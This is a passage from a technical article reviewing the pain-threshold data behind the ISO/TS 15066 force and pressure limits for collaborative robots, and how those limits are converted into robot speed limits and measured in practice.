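The researchers warn that their results can't readily be applied to people who are ill. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may feel no pain while the tissue is being crushed, and someone taking anticoagulants may bruise long before feeling pain. The study excluded both groups. BGIA's 2009 recommendations addressed this by requiring anyone at risk of a collision to be healthy, as judged by the company doctor.

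## Have later experiments confirmed the numbers?

Later experiments have only partly confirmed the limits in ISO/TS 15066. Since 2015, researchers in Germany and South Korea have measured pain-onset thresholds in about 280 more people, and at most points on the body pain began well below the limits. The main exceptions are the hands and lower legs under blunt contact, where several force limits are below the measured thresholds. Results also differ between laboratories, especially for pressure.

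### The Fraunhofer tests

The largest set of new measurements comes from Fraunhofer IFF in Magdeburg, which tested 112 people between 2015 and 2019 and obtained about 29,000 results. The German accident insurers paid for this work, as they had for the Mainz study. They wanted a single source for a complete set of limits, covering squeezes and knocks from both blunt and edged surfaces.

To test squeezes, the researchers used the same algometer system as the Mainz team, but for safety they drove it with a hand crank instead of a motor. The probe advanced about a millimetre per second until the volunteer felt slight pain and pressed a switch.

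To test knocks, the researchers built a pendulum that swung a weight into the body part at up to 1.25 m/s. Its mass was about 16 kg in one session and about 6 kg in another, at least three days later. Straps and cushions held the body part in place. They began gently and raised the speed in steps of 0.05 m/s (0.01 m/s at the head), with about five seconds between blows, until the volunteer said "stop".

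A knock is over before anyone can react to it, so the exact threshold stays unknown. If the last painless blow had a peak force $L$ and the first painful one a peak force $R$, the researchers estimated the threshold as

$$z = \frac{L + R}{2}.$$

A person who felt no pain at 180 N but did at 200 N therefore counts as having a threshold of 190 N. If the first blow hurt, the researchers used half its force as the threshold. If even the fastest blow was painless, they used its full force, which understates that person's true threshold.

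The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles just before contact. This setup is a little closer to a real collision than the Mainz procedure, although these volunteers also knew that something was about to press on them.

The researchers used two probes. The semi-sharp probe, which tests the pressure limits, had the same shape as the Mainz probe and also carried a pressure film. The blunt probe was a foam disc 30 mm across, which spread the load so evenly that no distinct pressure peak formed. Its area of about 7 cm² lies far along the flat part of the force-area curve, where only the force limit matters, so this probe tests the force limits.

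They covered 28 of the 29 points. The doctors involved ruled out the neck muscle, because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a volunteer might have lost consciousness and fallen.

### How the measurements compare with the limits

Fraunhofer IFF followed the convention in ISO/TS 15066 and took the third quartile of the thresholds at each point, rounded to the nearest ten. Each cell in the table below gives the current limit followed by the value Fraunhofer IFF recommends.

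| Point on the body | Quasi-static pressure (N/cm²) | Quasi-static force (N) | Transient pressure (N/cm²) | Transient force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 110 / 30 | 65 / 50 | none / 50 | none / 70 |
| Shoulder joint | 160 / 60 | 210 / 70 | 320 / 110 | 420 / 110 |
| Lowest lumbar vertebra | 210 / 70 | 210 / 100 | 420 / 180 | 420 / 200 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 / 40 | 110 / 60 | 280 / 50 | 220 / 80 |
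| Palm, non-dominant | 260 / 70 | 140 / 160 | 520 / 290 | 280 / 360 |
| Back of the hand, non-dominant | 190 / 180 | 140 / 140 | 380 / 470 | 280 / 250 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 / 80 | 220 / 160 | 500 / 160 | 440 / 220 |
| Middle of the shin | 220 / 210 | 130 / 150 | 440 / 410 | 260 / 270 |

For squeezes, the recommended force is below the limit at 18 of the 28 tested points and above it at nine, all on the hands or lower legs. For knocks, the recommended forces are also below the limit on the back and shoulders, at 110 to 200 N against a limit of 420 N. On the hands and fingers they range from 250 to 480 N and exceed the limit of 280 N at seven of the nine points.

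The Mainz data left open whether a broad push within the force limit hurts. These tests also show that on the trunk it usually does. At the breastbone, three quarters of the pain thresholds were 90 N or lower, although the limit for the chest is 140 N. At the shoulder joint, the highest of 200 readings was 168 N, so everyone in that group would have felt pain before the force reached the limit of 210 N.

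Whether this counts against the force limits depends on whether they are meant to prevent pain or only injury. They are based on injury data, and a padded push of 210 N on the shoulder might hurt without leaving a mark. But *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the journal article on the Fraunhofer tests, interprets ISO/TS 15066 as prohibiting any unintended contact beyond the onset of pain. By that standard, the force limits for the trunk are too high.

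The current table has no transient force limits for the head. Based on the tests, Fraunhofer IFF proposes limits of 130 N for the forehead, 80 N for the temple and 70 N for the jaw muscle.

### How much more a body can take in a knock

Setting the force limit for knocks at twice the limit for squeezes is fair on average, but wrong for many parts of the body. Across the 28 tested points, the measured factor averages about 1.8, and it is below two at 17 of them. It ranges from 1.1 to 1.4 on the head, 1.2 to 2.0 on the trunk and 1.8 to 2.8 on the hands. Doubling therefore makes the limit too high for the breastbone and lower than necessary for most finger joints.

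The researchers tested the effect of the type of contact with a regression model. For person $i$, the logarithm of the force threshold $z_i$ is

$$\ln z_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_L + \beta_2 x_S + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $x_L$ indicates whether the contact is a squeeze or a knock, $x_S$ indicates whether the probe is semi-sharp or blunt, $\gamma_i$ is that person's general sensitivity, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. Because the model uses logarithms, going from a squeeze to a knock multiplies the threshold by $e^{\beta_1}$. The estimates of $\beta_1$ run from 0.205 at the pelvis to 0.995 at the end joint of the dominant forefinger, or factors of 1.2 to 2.7. Going from the semi-sharp probe to the blunt one multiplies the threshold by 1.3 to 2.7. Both effects were statistically significant at every tested point.

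The pressure factors vary even more, from 1.2 to 4.7. They are also less certain, because the squeeze pressures come from only 11 people.

### Do the Mainz pressures overstate the pain threshold?

The researchers squeezed those 11 people, a comparison group, with the semi-sharp probe to check that their own procedure gave the same results as the one in Mainz. The pressure results did not match. At 27 of the 28 points, the third quartile was below the Mainz value, often by more than half. Fraunhofer IFF states that it does not believe the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and strongly recommends its own values for future standards.

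Eleven people are too few to support such a recommendation on their own. The researchers took several readings from each person, so most points have 30 to 39 readings, but repeated readings from one person add little information about how people differ. With a random sample of 11, an interval with a 92% chance of containing the population's third quartile runs from the sample's median to its maximum.

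The force measurements make it unlikely that the group was simply unusually sensitive. At the jaw muscle, the median force at pain onset was 15 N in Mainz and 14 N in Magdeburg, while the median peak pressure was 66 N/cm² in Mainz and 26 N/cm² in Magdeburg. At the thigh, the third quartile for force was about 80 N in both places, but for pressure it was about 250 N/cm² in Mainz and 78 N/cm² in Magdeburg. The volunteers reported pain at nearly the same force from a probe of the same shape, but the two laboratories calculated very different peak pressures. Fraunhofer IFF similarly argues that a fundamental difference in procedure should have shifted the forces as well.

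The disagreement therefore most likely comes from how each team calculated peak pressure from its film readings. Neither film covered the whole probe. The Mainz team scaled up readings from the rounded rim and extrapolated into the corners. The Magdeburg team smoothed the images with a different filter and filled the gaps by interpolating between neighbouring readings, which, according to *A Statistical Model*, tends to lower the peak. They started a computer simulation of how the load is distributed in the corners, but their budget didn't cover it, and they acknowledge in the article that the interpolated values may be wrong.

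In the pendulum tests, which used groups of about 20 to 40 people, the peak pressure that hurt in a knock was lower than the Mainz limit for a squeeze at 18 of the 28 points. At the thigh, it was 160 N/cm², against a limit of 250 N/cm². That would mean people tolerate less pressure in a knock than in a squeeze, but the force measurements show the opposite at every point. Either the Mainz pressures are too high or the two teams' pressure readings are not comparable.

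On balance, Fraunhofer IFF has good grounds for doubting the Mainz pressures, but it hasn't shown that its own are correct. The Mainz researchers had already urged caution about several of their own peak values. The two groups also overlap, since M. Umbreit, of the woodworking and metalworking insurer BGHM, co-wrote both the Mainz journal article and *A Statistical Model*.

The disagreement matters to anyone who tests a robot, because a pressure limit is meaningful only together with the method used to measure the pressure. Suppose a block shaped like the probe presses on a thigh, and the tester's film and software behave like those in Magdeburg. If pressure grows in proportion to force, the reading reaches the limit of 250 N/cm² at about 260 N. The force limit of 220 N therefore applies first, and the contact can pass at up to 220 N, nearly three times the force by which most volunteers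 in both laboratories had reported pain.

The recommended value for the neck muscle has even less support, because nobody in Magdeburg measured it. The report multiplies the value for the jaw muscle by 1.1, which gives about 30 N/cm² for a squeeze. The later article instead multiplies the value for the temple by 1.2. With the report's figures, that change alone would more than double the estimate.

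### What the Korean studies add

Two teams at Kyung Hee University in South Korea have also measured pressure thresholds for squeezes, and both included the neck muscle. Park and colleagues tested 90 men at 15 points with a probe the same size as the one used in Mainz. The later trial in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* covered all 29 points in 40 men aged 20 to 29. The table below compares the third quartiles for pressure in N/cm², using the current limits to represent the Mainz data.

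| Point on the body | Current limit | 11 people, Magdeburg (2019) | 90 men, South Korea (2019) | 40 men, South Korea (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 | 61 |
| Neck muscle | 140 | not tested | 134 | 73 |
| Shoulder joint | 160 | 57 | 93 | 53 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 91 | 39 |
| Arm nerve | 180 | 70 | 78 | 59 |
| Back of the hand, non-dominant | 190 | 175 | 234 | 148 |
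| Thigh muscle | 250 | 78 | 94 | 71 |
| Middle of the shin | 220 | 210 | 145 | 87 |

In the 2022 trial, all 29 third quartiles for pain onset were below the pressure limits. Park and colleagues found a higher value only at the back of the hand, where their repeated measurements also agreed poorly.

This is better evidence against the pressure limits than the results from the small group in Magdeburg, even though the comparison favored the limits in two ways. All the Korean volunteers were men, who on average tolerated more than women in the Mainz study. Park and colleagues also had them continue past the first hint of pain and stop at 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, described to them as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Even so, the third quartile for the thigh was less than half the limit.

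The Korean results still differ by a factor of about two at the forehead and abdomen. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference, because the 2022 trial defined pain onset as mild pain. Age may also have contributed. Everyone in the 2022 trial was under 30, and in the 2019 study, men under 30 had lower average thresholds than older men at every point, by as much as a third.

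The laboratories again agree on force but not on pressure. Both Korean pressure values for the neck muscle are more than twice Fraunhofer IFF's estimate, while the 2022 trial found a force of 57 N at the neck, very close to the estimate of 60 N.

### From the first pain to the most a person can bear

In the 2022 trial, the researchers kept pressing after the volunteer first reported pain, and stopped when he could bear no more or felt that continuing might injure him. The results show where the limits lie between the onset of pain and this stopping point. The values below are again third quartiles.

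| Point on the body | Pressure: onset / limit / maximum bearable (N/cm²) | Force: onset / limit / maximum bearable (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 23 / 110 / 118 | 36 / 65 / 110 |
| Abdominal muscle | 39 / 140 / 167 | 37 / 110 / 149 |
| Pelvic bone | 122 / 210 / 322 | 67 / 180 / 178 |
| Back of the hand, non-dominant | 148 / 190 / 668 | 96 / 140 / 460 |
| Thigh muscle | 71 / 250 / 267 | 87 / 220 / 261 |

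At the back of the hand, the pressure limit is slightly above the onset of pain and far below the maximum. At the jaw and thigh, it is close to the pressure at which three quarters of the men could bear no more. Part of this difference may arise because laboratories measure pressure differently. The force columns don't have that problem, and the force limit is also much closer to the maximum at the thigh than at the hand. At the pelvis, the force limit is slightly above the maximum.

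The researchers call limits based on pain onset overly conservative. They propose using maximum bearable pain as the criterion so that robots can work faster, because bruises were rare and minor even at that level. The trial suggests that healthy young men can take such loads without serious harm. But these men had agreed to the pain and could end it at any moment, so the result doesn't settle what an employer may reasonably let a robot do to someone who isn't expecting it.

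### Knocks against a body that can move

In a real bump, the body part recoils, but the straps in Magdeburg prevented most of that movement. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes a trial in which 37 men aged 19 to 32 were struck while their bodies were free to move. A pendulum of about 13 kg hit the upper arm and thigh at speeds that rose from 0.8 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s, to at most 2 m/s. The researchers used an aluminium wedge with an edge radius of 5 mm and a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm.

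| Point on the body | Current transient force limit (N) | Wedge, body free (N) | Cylinder, body free (N) | Foam disc, body strapped, Magdeburg (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deltoid muscle (upper arm) | 300 | 168 | 272 | 130 |
| Thigh muscle | 440 | 255 | 311 | 220 |

All the measured values are below the limits, although the value for the cylinder on the upper arm is close. The Korean volunteers, all men who were free to move, tolerated more force than the strapped volunteers in Magdeburg. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the straps, because the probes were different and 16 of the 40 Magdeburg volunteers in these tests were women.

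The shape of the striking surface made a large difference. On the same upper arms, the third quartile was 168 N for the wedge and 272 N for the cylinder, so a single force limit per body region can't describe the pain threshold for every robot surface. The researchers also tried to measure pressure, but discarded the data because the film didn't cover the contact reliably and was probably too slow for the brief peak. The transient pressures from Magdeburg also came from a film, which is a reason for caution about them too.

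### Limits for a chosen group of people

Differences between people are larger than most of the differences between laboratories. When Fraunhofer IFF squeezed thighs with the foam disc, the readings ranged from 33 to 306 N.

*A Statistical Model* lets its users choose which percentile of a group a limit should represent. It fits a log-logistic distribution to the thresholds, a skewed curve with a long tail of very tolerant people. In such a distribution, the force or pressure $y_q$ that a share $q$ of the thresholds do not exceed is

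$$y_q = m\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the median and $\alpha$ describes how closely the thresholds cluster around it. At points where sex makes a clear difference, the median shifts with the proportion of men in the group. The limits proposed in the article use $q = 0.75$ and assume that 70% of the workers are men.

The Korean impact trial used the same type of distribution, so its results can illustrate the calculation. For the cylinder on the upper arm, the median was 226 N and the third quartile 272 N, a ratio of 1.2. The term in brackets is 3 at the third quartile and 1/9 at the tenth percentile. Since 9 is the square of 3, the tenth percentile is the median divided by the square of that ratio:

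$$y_{0.1} = \frac{226\ \text{N}}{1.2^2} \approx 157\ \text{N}.$$

A limit that spared nine in ten of these men any pain would thus be about 157 N, roughly half the current 300 N.

R. Behrens, who led the Fraunhofer work, told The Robot Report that models of pain and bruising could be "hardwired into the robot". According to the article, however, its limits are valid only at the tested points, because sensitivity can change considerably within a small area of skin. Applying them to contact even a few centimetres from a tested point is therefore an extrapolation.

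### Does staying below the pain threshold prevent injury?

The Magdeburg researchers tested whether pain comes before injury by striking volunteers on the arm and hand with increasing force until a bruise or swelling appeared. They waited more than a week between increases (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019, *From Head to Toe*).

Behrens, Pliske and Piatek later reported results for 22 people and four points on the hand and arm. They calculated the load at which a quarter of people would be injured and compared it with existing pain limits. The pain limits gave suitable protection against impact injuries, but not at every point.

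*A Statistical Model* cites early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the pain-onset limit. If that ratio applied to the whole body, which nobody has shown, injury to the shoulder joint would begin at about 210 N, which is also the current force limit for a squeeze there. However, the 2019 slides by Behrens and Elkmann list the observation that pain thresholds exceeded injury thresholds. They also note that a visual examination misses injuries that magnetic resonance imaging can detect, so the measured injury threshold may depend on how carefully doctors look for injuries.

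Few volunteers will agree to be bruised, so some researchers use animal tissue. The experiments in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) used pig feet in place of human hands and varied the shape, mass and speed of the impactor. Such tests can continue well past the point of bruising, but they can't show when a person would feel pain.

### Why new limits also need new test equipment

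The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept the limits from 2016, although the Fraunhofer values had been available since 2019. One technical obstacle is that new limits can't simply replace the old ones in the table. To test a robot, engineers let it strike a measuring device containing a spring that imitates the body part. ISO/TS 15066 specifies the spring's stiffness, but according to *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021), these stiffness values come from the same unverified literature survey as the preliminary limits.

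A spring that is too soft lowers the peak force in a collision, so a robot could pass the test and still hit a person too hard. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that combining the new limits with the old stiffness values would give incorrect results and could endanger workers.

They therefore derived new stiffness values from the pendulum tests. For each point, they plotted force against how far the tissue compressed and approximated the curve with two straight lines, a shallow one for the first soft contact and a steeper one for the rest. The slope of the steeper line gives the spring rate for the measuring device. To limit the number of springs, they grouped points with similar slopes and allowed an error of up to 25%.

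These curves come only from impacts with the semi-sharp probe. The researchers left out the impacts with the foam disc because it compressed, and they couldn't separate its deformation from that of the body. They also left out the squeeze tests, in which the tissue responded more softly because the probe moved slowly.

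## How does a force limit become a speed limit, and how accurate is the result?

ISO/TS 15066 supplies a formula that converts the force limit for a body region, such as 280 N for a hand, into the highest speed at which the robot may strike it. Integrators need a speed limit because they can set the robot's speed beforehand but can't program the force of a collision, which arises only on contact, when the arm is already moving at that speed.

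The formula takes a minute to apply, but it isn't accurate enough to rely on for a hand that can't move away. When two research teams drove commercial robots into force sensors, some impacts exceeded 1.5 times the predicted force. Engineers therefore have to measure the contact, which takes hours.

### Two masses and a spring

The model reduces a collision to motion along a single line. The robot is a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, and the body part is a mass $m_H$ at rest. A spring of stiffness $k$ between them represents the soft tissue. For the hand, ISO uses 75 N/mm, so each millimetre of compression takes another 75 N.

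On contact, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away. It goes on compressing until both move at the same speed $v_*$, and at that moment the force is greatest. Momentum is conserved, so

$$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_*.$$

The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}.$$

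The quantity $\mu$ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The model assumes that all the missing energy is now in the spring. A spring pressing with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, and setting the two energies equal gives

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

Force is proportional to speed and to the square root of both reduced mass and stiffness, so halving the speed halves the force, but halving the reduced mass lowers it by only about 30%.

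Zanella and colleagues, who reconstruct this derivation, show that the formula doesn't need ISO's assumption of a perfectly inelastic collision, in which the bodies don't spring apart, because the force peaks before any rebound begins. Other simplifications matter more. The model treats tissue as a linear spring, which it isn't, and leaves out what the robot's motors do during the impact.

The speed in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the person. If a person reaches toward the arm at 0.5 m/s, the robot has to move 0.5 m/s more slowly to keep the impact the same.

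### A free hand and a trapped hand

The UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots, has a mass of 10.87 kg for the purposes of the formula, according to Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification. ISO gives the hand a mass of 0.6 kg. If the hand can recoil, the reduced mass is about 0.569 kg, and the transient force limit of 280 N allows a speed of

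$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.569 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 1.36\ \text{m/s}.$$

A hand pressed against a table can't recoil. The usual way to represent this is to make $m_H$ infinite, so that $1/m_H$ vanishes and the reduced mass equals the full mass of the robot:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{10.87 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 0.31\ \text{m/s}.$$

The tissue absorbs about 0.52 joules in both cases. At 1.36 m/s the robot carries about 10 joules, but the free hand is pushed away, and only a twentieth of that energy compresses it. At 0.31 m/s the robot carries 0.52 joules, all of which compresses the trapped hand. If the integrator allows 1.36 m/s and the hand is resting on a fixture, the model predicts a peak force of about 1,220 N, more than four times the limit.

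Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the same collision model, without treating the hand's mass as infinite. With the quasi-static limit of 140 N and a hand mass of 0.6 kg, the formula gives a speed limit of 0.68 m/s for a UR10e hitting a trapped hand. If the hand is treated as immovable, the limit falls to 0.16 m/s. They conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk of clamping, and recommend using an infinite mass wherever a body part could become trapped.

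### How heavy is a robot arm?

The relevant mass is the effective mass, which depends on the location and direction of the contact. For example, a door moves easily when someone pushes the handle at a right angle to the door, but it doesn't move when they push the same handle toward the hinges. A robot arm has several hinges, so its effective mass also depends on the arm's pose.

ISO replaces all this with one number for each robot,

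$$m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L,$$

where $M$ is the total mass of the moving parts and $m_L$ is the payload, including the tool. If the UR10e picks up a 5 kg workpiece, its effective mass rises to 15.87 kg and its permitted speed against a trapped hand falls from 0.31 to 0.26 m/s. Against a free hand the speed hardly changes, because the hand is so much lighter than the robot that its own mass dominates the result.

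Even $M$ can be hard to find. Kirschner and colleagues obtained reliable masses from the manufacturer for only one of the four robots they tested. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) puts the moving mass of a UR10e at about 30 kg, which makes the effective mass 15 kg instead of the 10.87 kg that follows from Kirschner and colleagues' figures. A protective skin weighing 1.8 kg explains only a small part of the difference. The speed limit for a trapped hand is 0.26 m/s with the higher effective mass and 0.31 m/s with the lower one.

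ISO also adjusts the masses it uses for parts of the human body. According to Zanella and colleagues, a typical man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO assigns it 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but ISO assigns it the mass of the whole body, 75 kg, because a standing person can't pull a leg away from an impact.

### Does a larger contact area allow a higher speed?

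Zanella and colleagues also write that the tabulated force limits typically assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm². On this view, an engineer who knows that the real area is 2 cm² may double both the force limit and the speed limit.

This remark conflicts with the account of the insurers' association, DGUV, which derives the force limits from literature on injuries, without reference to a nominal area. It also doesn't fit the limits for the hand. At 1 cm², the pressure limits would permit 190 to 300 N, but the force limit is 140 N. Zanella and colleagues themselves name the insurers' 2009 recommendations as one source of the limits.

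Doubling the limit for a 2 cm² contact on the hand would allow a sustained squeeze of 280 N.

The permitted speed depends on contact area when that area is small. If a UR10e carries a tool with a contact area of 0.1 cm², the transient pressure limit permits at most 38 N on the back of the non-dominant hand, even if the load is spread evenly. The formula then allows 0.04 m/s against a trapped hand, about an eighth of the speed for a broad contact.

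### When is a brief contact "transient"?

To use the formula, an engineer has to choose a force limit, and ISO/TS 15066 doesn't make clear which one to choose. Kirschner and colleagues found that the document defines the two types of contact in conflicting ways. The definitions near the start depend on whether the body part can recoil, but later in the document the duration of the contact matters as well.

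Suppose a robot comes down on a hand lying on a table, detects the collision and immediately retreats. The contact is quasi-static under the early definition, because the hand can't recoil, but not under the later one, because the pressure doesn't last. Many collaborative robots retreat this way, so the case is common.

Kirschner and colleagues list several ways of assessing such a contact. For the UR10e, three possible combinations of hand mass and force limit give very different speeds:

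| Treatment of the brief contact | Mass of the hand | Force limit (N) | Speed from the formula (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, with the ordinary hand mass | 0.6 kg | 280 | 1.36 |
| Transient, with a trapped hand | infinite | 280 | 0.31 |
| Quasi-static, with a trapped hand | infinite | 140 | 0.16 |

The highest speed is almost nine times the lowest. Kirschner and colleagues consider it most realistic to treat the hand as trapped and the force as brief. DGUV checks the initial peak and the remaining force separately, which is compatible with this view. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) also counts an impact on a constrained body part as transient if no clamping follows.

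Kirschner and colleagues propose dropping the ambiguous terms and using "constrained" and "unconstrained" to describe whether the person can move away, and "dynamic" and "quasi-static" to describe the phases of the force.

### Four robots and a force sensor

To test the formula, Kirschner and colleagues calculated a speed for each of four commercial robots, assuming a trapped hand and a limit of 280 N. They then drove each robot's flange, the plate where a tool attaches, into a sensor that imitates a hand. They tested one position near the middle of the robot's working area and one farther out.

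| Robot | Mass from ISO's formula (kg) | Speed in the test (m/s) | Force at the central position (N) | Force at the outer position (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika | 5.54 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.75 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Universal Robots UR10e | 10.87 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 11.35 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

Five of the eight forces exceeded 280 N. The Techman result is particularly surprising. For lack of better data, the researchers had used the robot's total mass, including parts that don't move, which should have made the predicted force too high. Instead, the robot hit the sensor with 427 N. (S. Haddadin, one of the team, declared that he owned shares in Franka Emika.)

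The speeds in the test were 7 to 10% lower than the formula gives. Kirschner and colleagues say only that the speeds were rounded, which can't explain a nearly equal shortfall for every robot. The lower speeds also make the formula seem more accurate than it is. At the speeds in the table, it predicts about 253 to 258 N, so the Techman's impact force at the central position was about 1.65 times the prediction.

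For contact with the back, Kirschner and colleagues report the opposite error. Most of the forces they measured were far below the 420 N limit, and they conclude that the formula slows the robot unnecessarily. The published speeds cast doubt on this conclusion. For the Franka robot and an immovable back, with ISO's stiffness of 35 N/mm, the formula gives 0.95 m/s, but the paper's table lists 0.40 m/s, the same speed as for the hand. At 0.40 m/s the formula predicts 176 N, and the measured forces were 191 and 147 N. For the KUKA and Techman robots, the same calculation gives about 175 N, but the measured forces ranged from 237 to 311 N.

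If the listed speeds are correct, the formula also underestimated the force in most of these impacts. The apparent overestimate would come from comparing the measurements with the 420 N limit instead of the force predicted for the robots' actual speed.

### Why a better estimate of the mass did not help

Since ISO's formula for the robot's mass ignores pose and direction, a natural remedy is to calculate the effective mass for the particular impact. Roboticists have a standard expression for this:

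$$\frac{1}{m_u} = u^{\mathsf T} J(q)\, M(q)^{-1} J(q)^{\mathsf T} u.$$

$q$ is the joint angles and $u$ is the direction of contact. The matrix $M(q)$ describes the arm's inertia in that pose, and $J(q)$ relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. For the door, the expression gives a small mass when $u$ is at a right angle to the door and an infinite mass when $u$ points toward the hinges.

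Kirschner and colleagues could test the refined mass only on the Franka robot, because they had no full dynamic model for the others. The refinement lowered the robot's effective mass from 5.54 to 2.9 kg, so the formula allowed a higher speed, and they ran the robot at 0.55 m/s. The refined mass made the prediction worse, with forces of 413 N at the central position and 347 N at the outer one.

Solving $F = v\sqrt{mk}$ for the mass with the forces from the Franka's four impacts on the imitation hand gives values between 4.3 and 7.5 kg. All are well above 2.9 kg, and ISO's cruder figure of 5.54 kg falls within that range.

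A likely reason is that the model treats the robot as a loose block sliding into a spring, ignoring its motors and controller. In the model, a UR10e takes about 19 milliseconds to reach peak force against a trapped hand. During that time the motors may keep driving the arm forward until the controller detects the collision, and may then brake or reverse it. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that an adequate model would need the robot's contact sensitivity, force thresholds and braking distance, and that these vary with its pose. Svarny and colleagues also suspect that the controller affects even the first phase of the impact. When they lowered the torque limit on a KUKA arm from 30 to 10 newton-metres, the forces fell by about 5% on average.

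Their experiment also shows how much the force depends on where the impact happens. They drove a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa 7 downward onto a sensor at different heights and distances from the base, for a total of 934 impacts, and fitted an equation that predicts the force at any point in the tested area. For the UR10e moving at 0.25 m/s, 14 cm above its base, the equation gives about 465 N at a distance of 52 cm and 228 N at 89 cm. With their estimate of the robot's mass, ISO's formula gives 265 N at both distances.

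Such a map can be quite accurate. Impacts at nine positions and three speeds were enough to fit one, and its worst underestimate was about 4% for the UR10e and 9% for the KUKA. The map also lets a robot move faster where its arm hits with less force. At 80 cm from the base and 40 cm above it, the UR10e could move at 0.36 m/s without exceeding 280 N, compared with 0.26 m/s from the formula. But Svarny and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for other robots, collision directions or points on the arm.

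They also found that the UR10e bounced off the sensor, so it didn't keep squeezing, while the KUKA stayed in contact and oscillated. Under their interpretation of ISO/TS 15066, the limit for the same trapped hand would therefore be 280 N with the UR10e and 140 N with the KUKA, purely because the manufacturers programmed different reactions.

A robot can also adjust its speed during the task. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) tested a controller that does this, and every force measured on a fixed sensor stayed within its limit.

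### How engineers measure a contact

ISO/TS 15066 lists limits but doesn't explain how to measure a contact. The Robotic Industries Association's *RIA TR R15.806-2018* (2018) provided a method for the United States, and ISO (2023) later published an international one, ISO/PAS 5672. DGUV's guidance sheet describes the basic equipment.

The device's spring stiffness ranges from 10 N/mm for the abdomen to 150 N/mm for the skull, and an elastic pad on top represents the body's soft surface. A force sensor records the total force. A pressure-sensitive film or mat shows where the load concentrates, in the same impact or a separate one.

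The engineer fixes the measuring device where the body part would be, runs the robot into it and compares the readings with the limits. DGUV asks for at least 1,000 readings per second, because a contact can be very short. A filter then removes vibrations above about 100 Hz, which don't normally occur in a real contact. Any speed or force setting that isn't a certified safety function has to be switched off or set to its worst case for the test, since it could fail when a person is in the way.

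The pad makes the device softer than the model assumes. According to IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a typical 7 mm pad has a stiffness of about 130 N/mm. On top of a 75 N/mm spring, it gives a combined stiffness of

$$k = \left(\frac{1}{75} + \frac{1}{130}\right)^{-1} \approx 48\ \text{N/mm}.$$

According to the collision formula, the padded device should record a force about 20% lower than a bare 75 N/mm spring would. Svarny and colleagues used a padded sensor and still recorded forces far above the prediction at some positions, so the formula's real error there is probably larger than their comparison suggests.

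DGUV reports that changing the spring made only a slight difference in practice, although the formula predicts about a third less force on a 25 N/mm spring than on a 75 N/mm one with the pad in place. It suggests that the 75 N/mm spring may be enough if the robot can't reach the head or neck. IFA's partial explanation is that the effective mass of many robots increases when they hit something softer. One reason may be that a softer contact lasts longer, which gives the motors and the rest of the arm more time to add to the push. Whatever the reason, this increase contradicts the assumption in ISO's formula that effective mass is a fixed property of the robot.

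IFA recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard device and one with a soft one. Its spreadsheet then converts each force limit into an equivalent for the device in use. It first calculates the energy $E$ that the body part may absorb after the force has reached the robot's detection threshold $F_D$. The equivalent limit is the force at which a device of stiffness $k$ has absorbed the same energy:

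$$F_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{F_D^2 + 2kE}.$$

In IFA's example, the robot detects a collision at 50 N. The limits for the hand are 250 N and 205 N/cm², measured on a padded device with a stiffness of 75 N/mm. Those for the arm are 150 N and 145 N/cm², measured on a padded device with a stiffness of 25 N/mm. These limits come from the later Fraunhofer tests rather than Annex A. IFA warns that the spreadsheet gives an idealised value and does not account for how the robot's controller behaves.

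Free impacts, such as a bump in open air, are harder to imitate because a fixed device can't recoil, so it records more force than the person would feel. For the UR10e and a free hand, the modeled reading is about 4.4 times the true force. DGUV still fixes the device because the results are easier to reproduce. ISO/PAS 5672 includes two alternatives, a device with a moving measuring unit and a conversion from the fixed reading. ISO excludes friction and shearing from the method, so it doesn't cover a sleeve rubbing against an arm as a robot pulls it along.

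### What the measurements cost

Kirschner and colleagues timed their own tests and found that preparing one contact position took about half an hour. Each change of speed took about 3 minutes, and three repeat impacts took about 1 minute. They needed about six trials to find the fastest permissible speed, so testing a single body part at a single position took about 52 minutes in total.

A small installation with three contact points and two relevant body parts would therefore take

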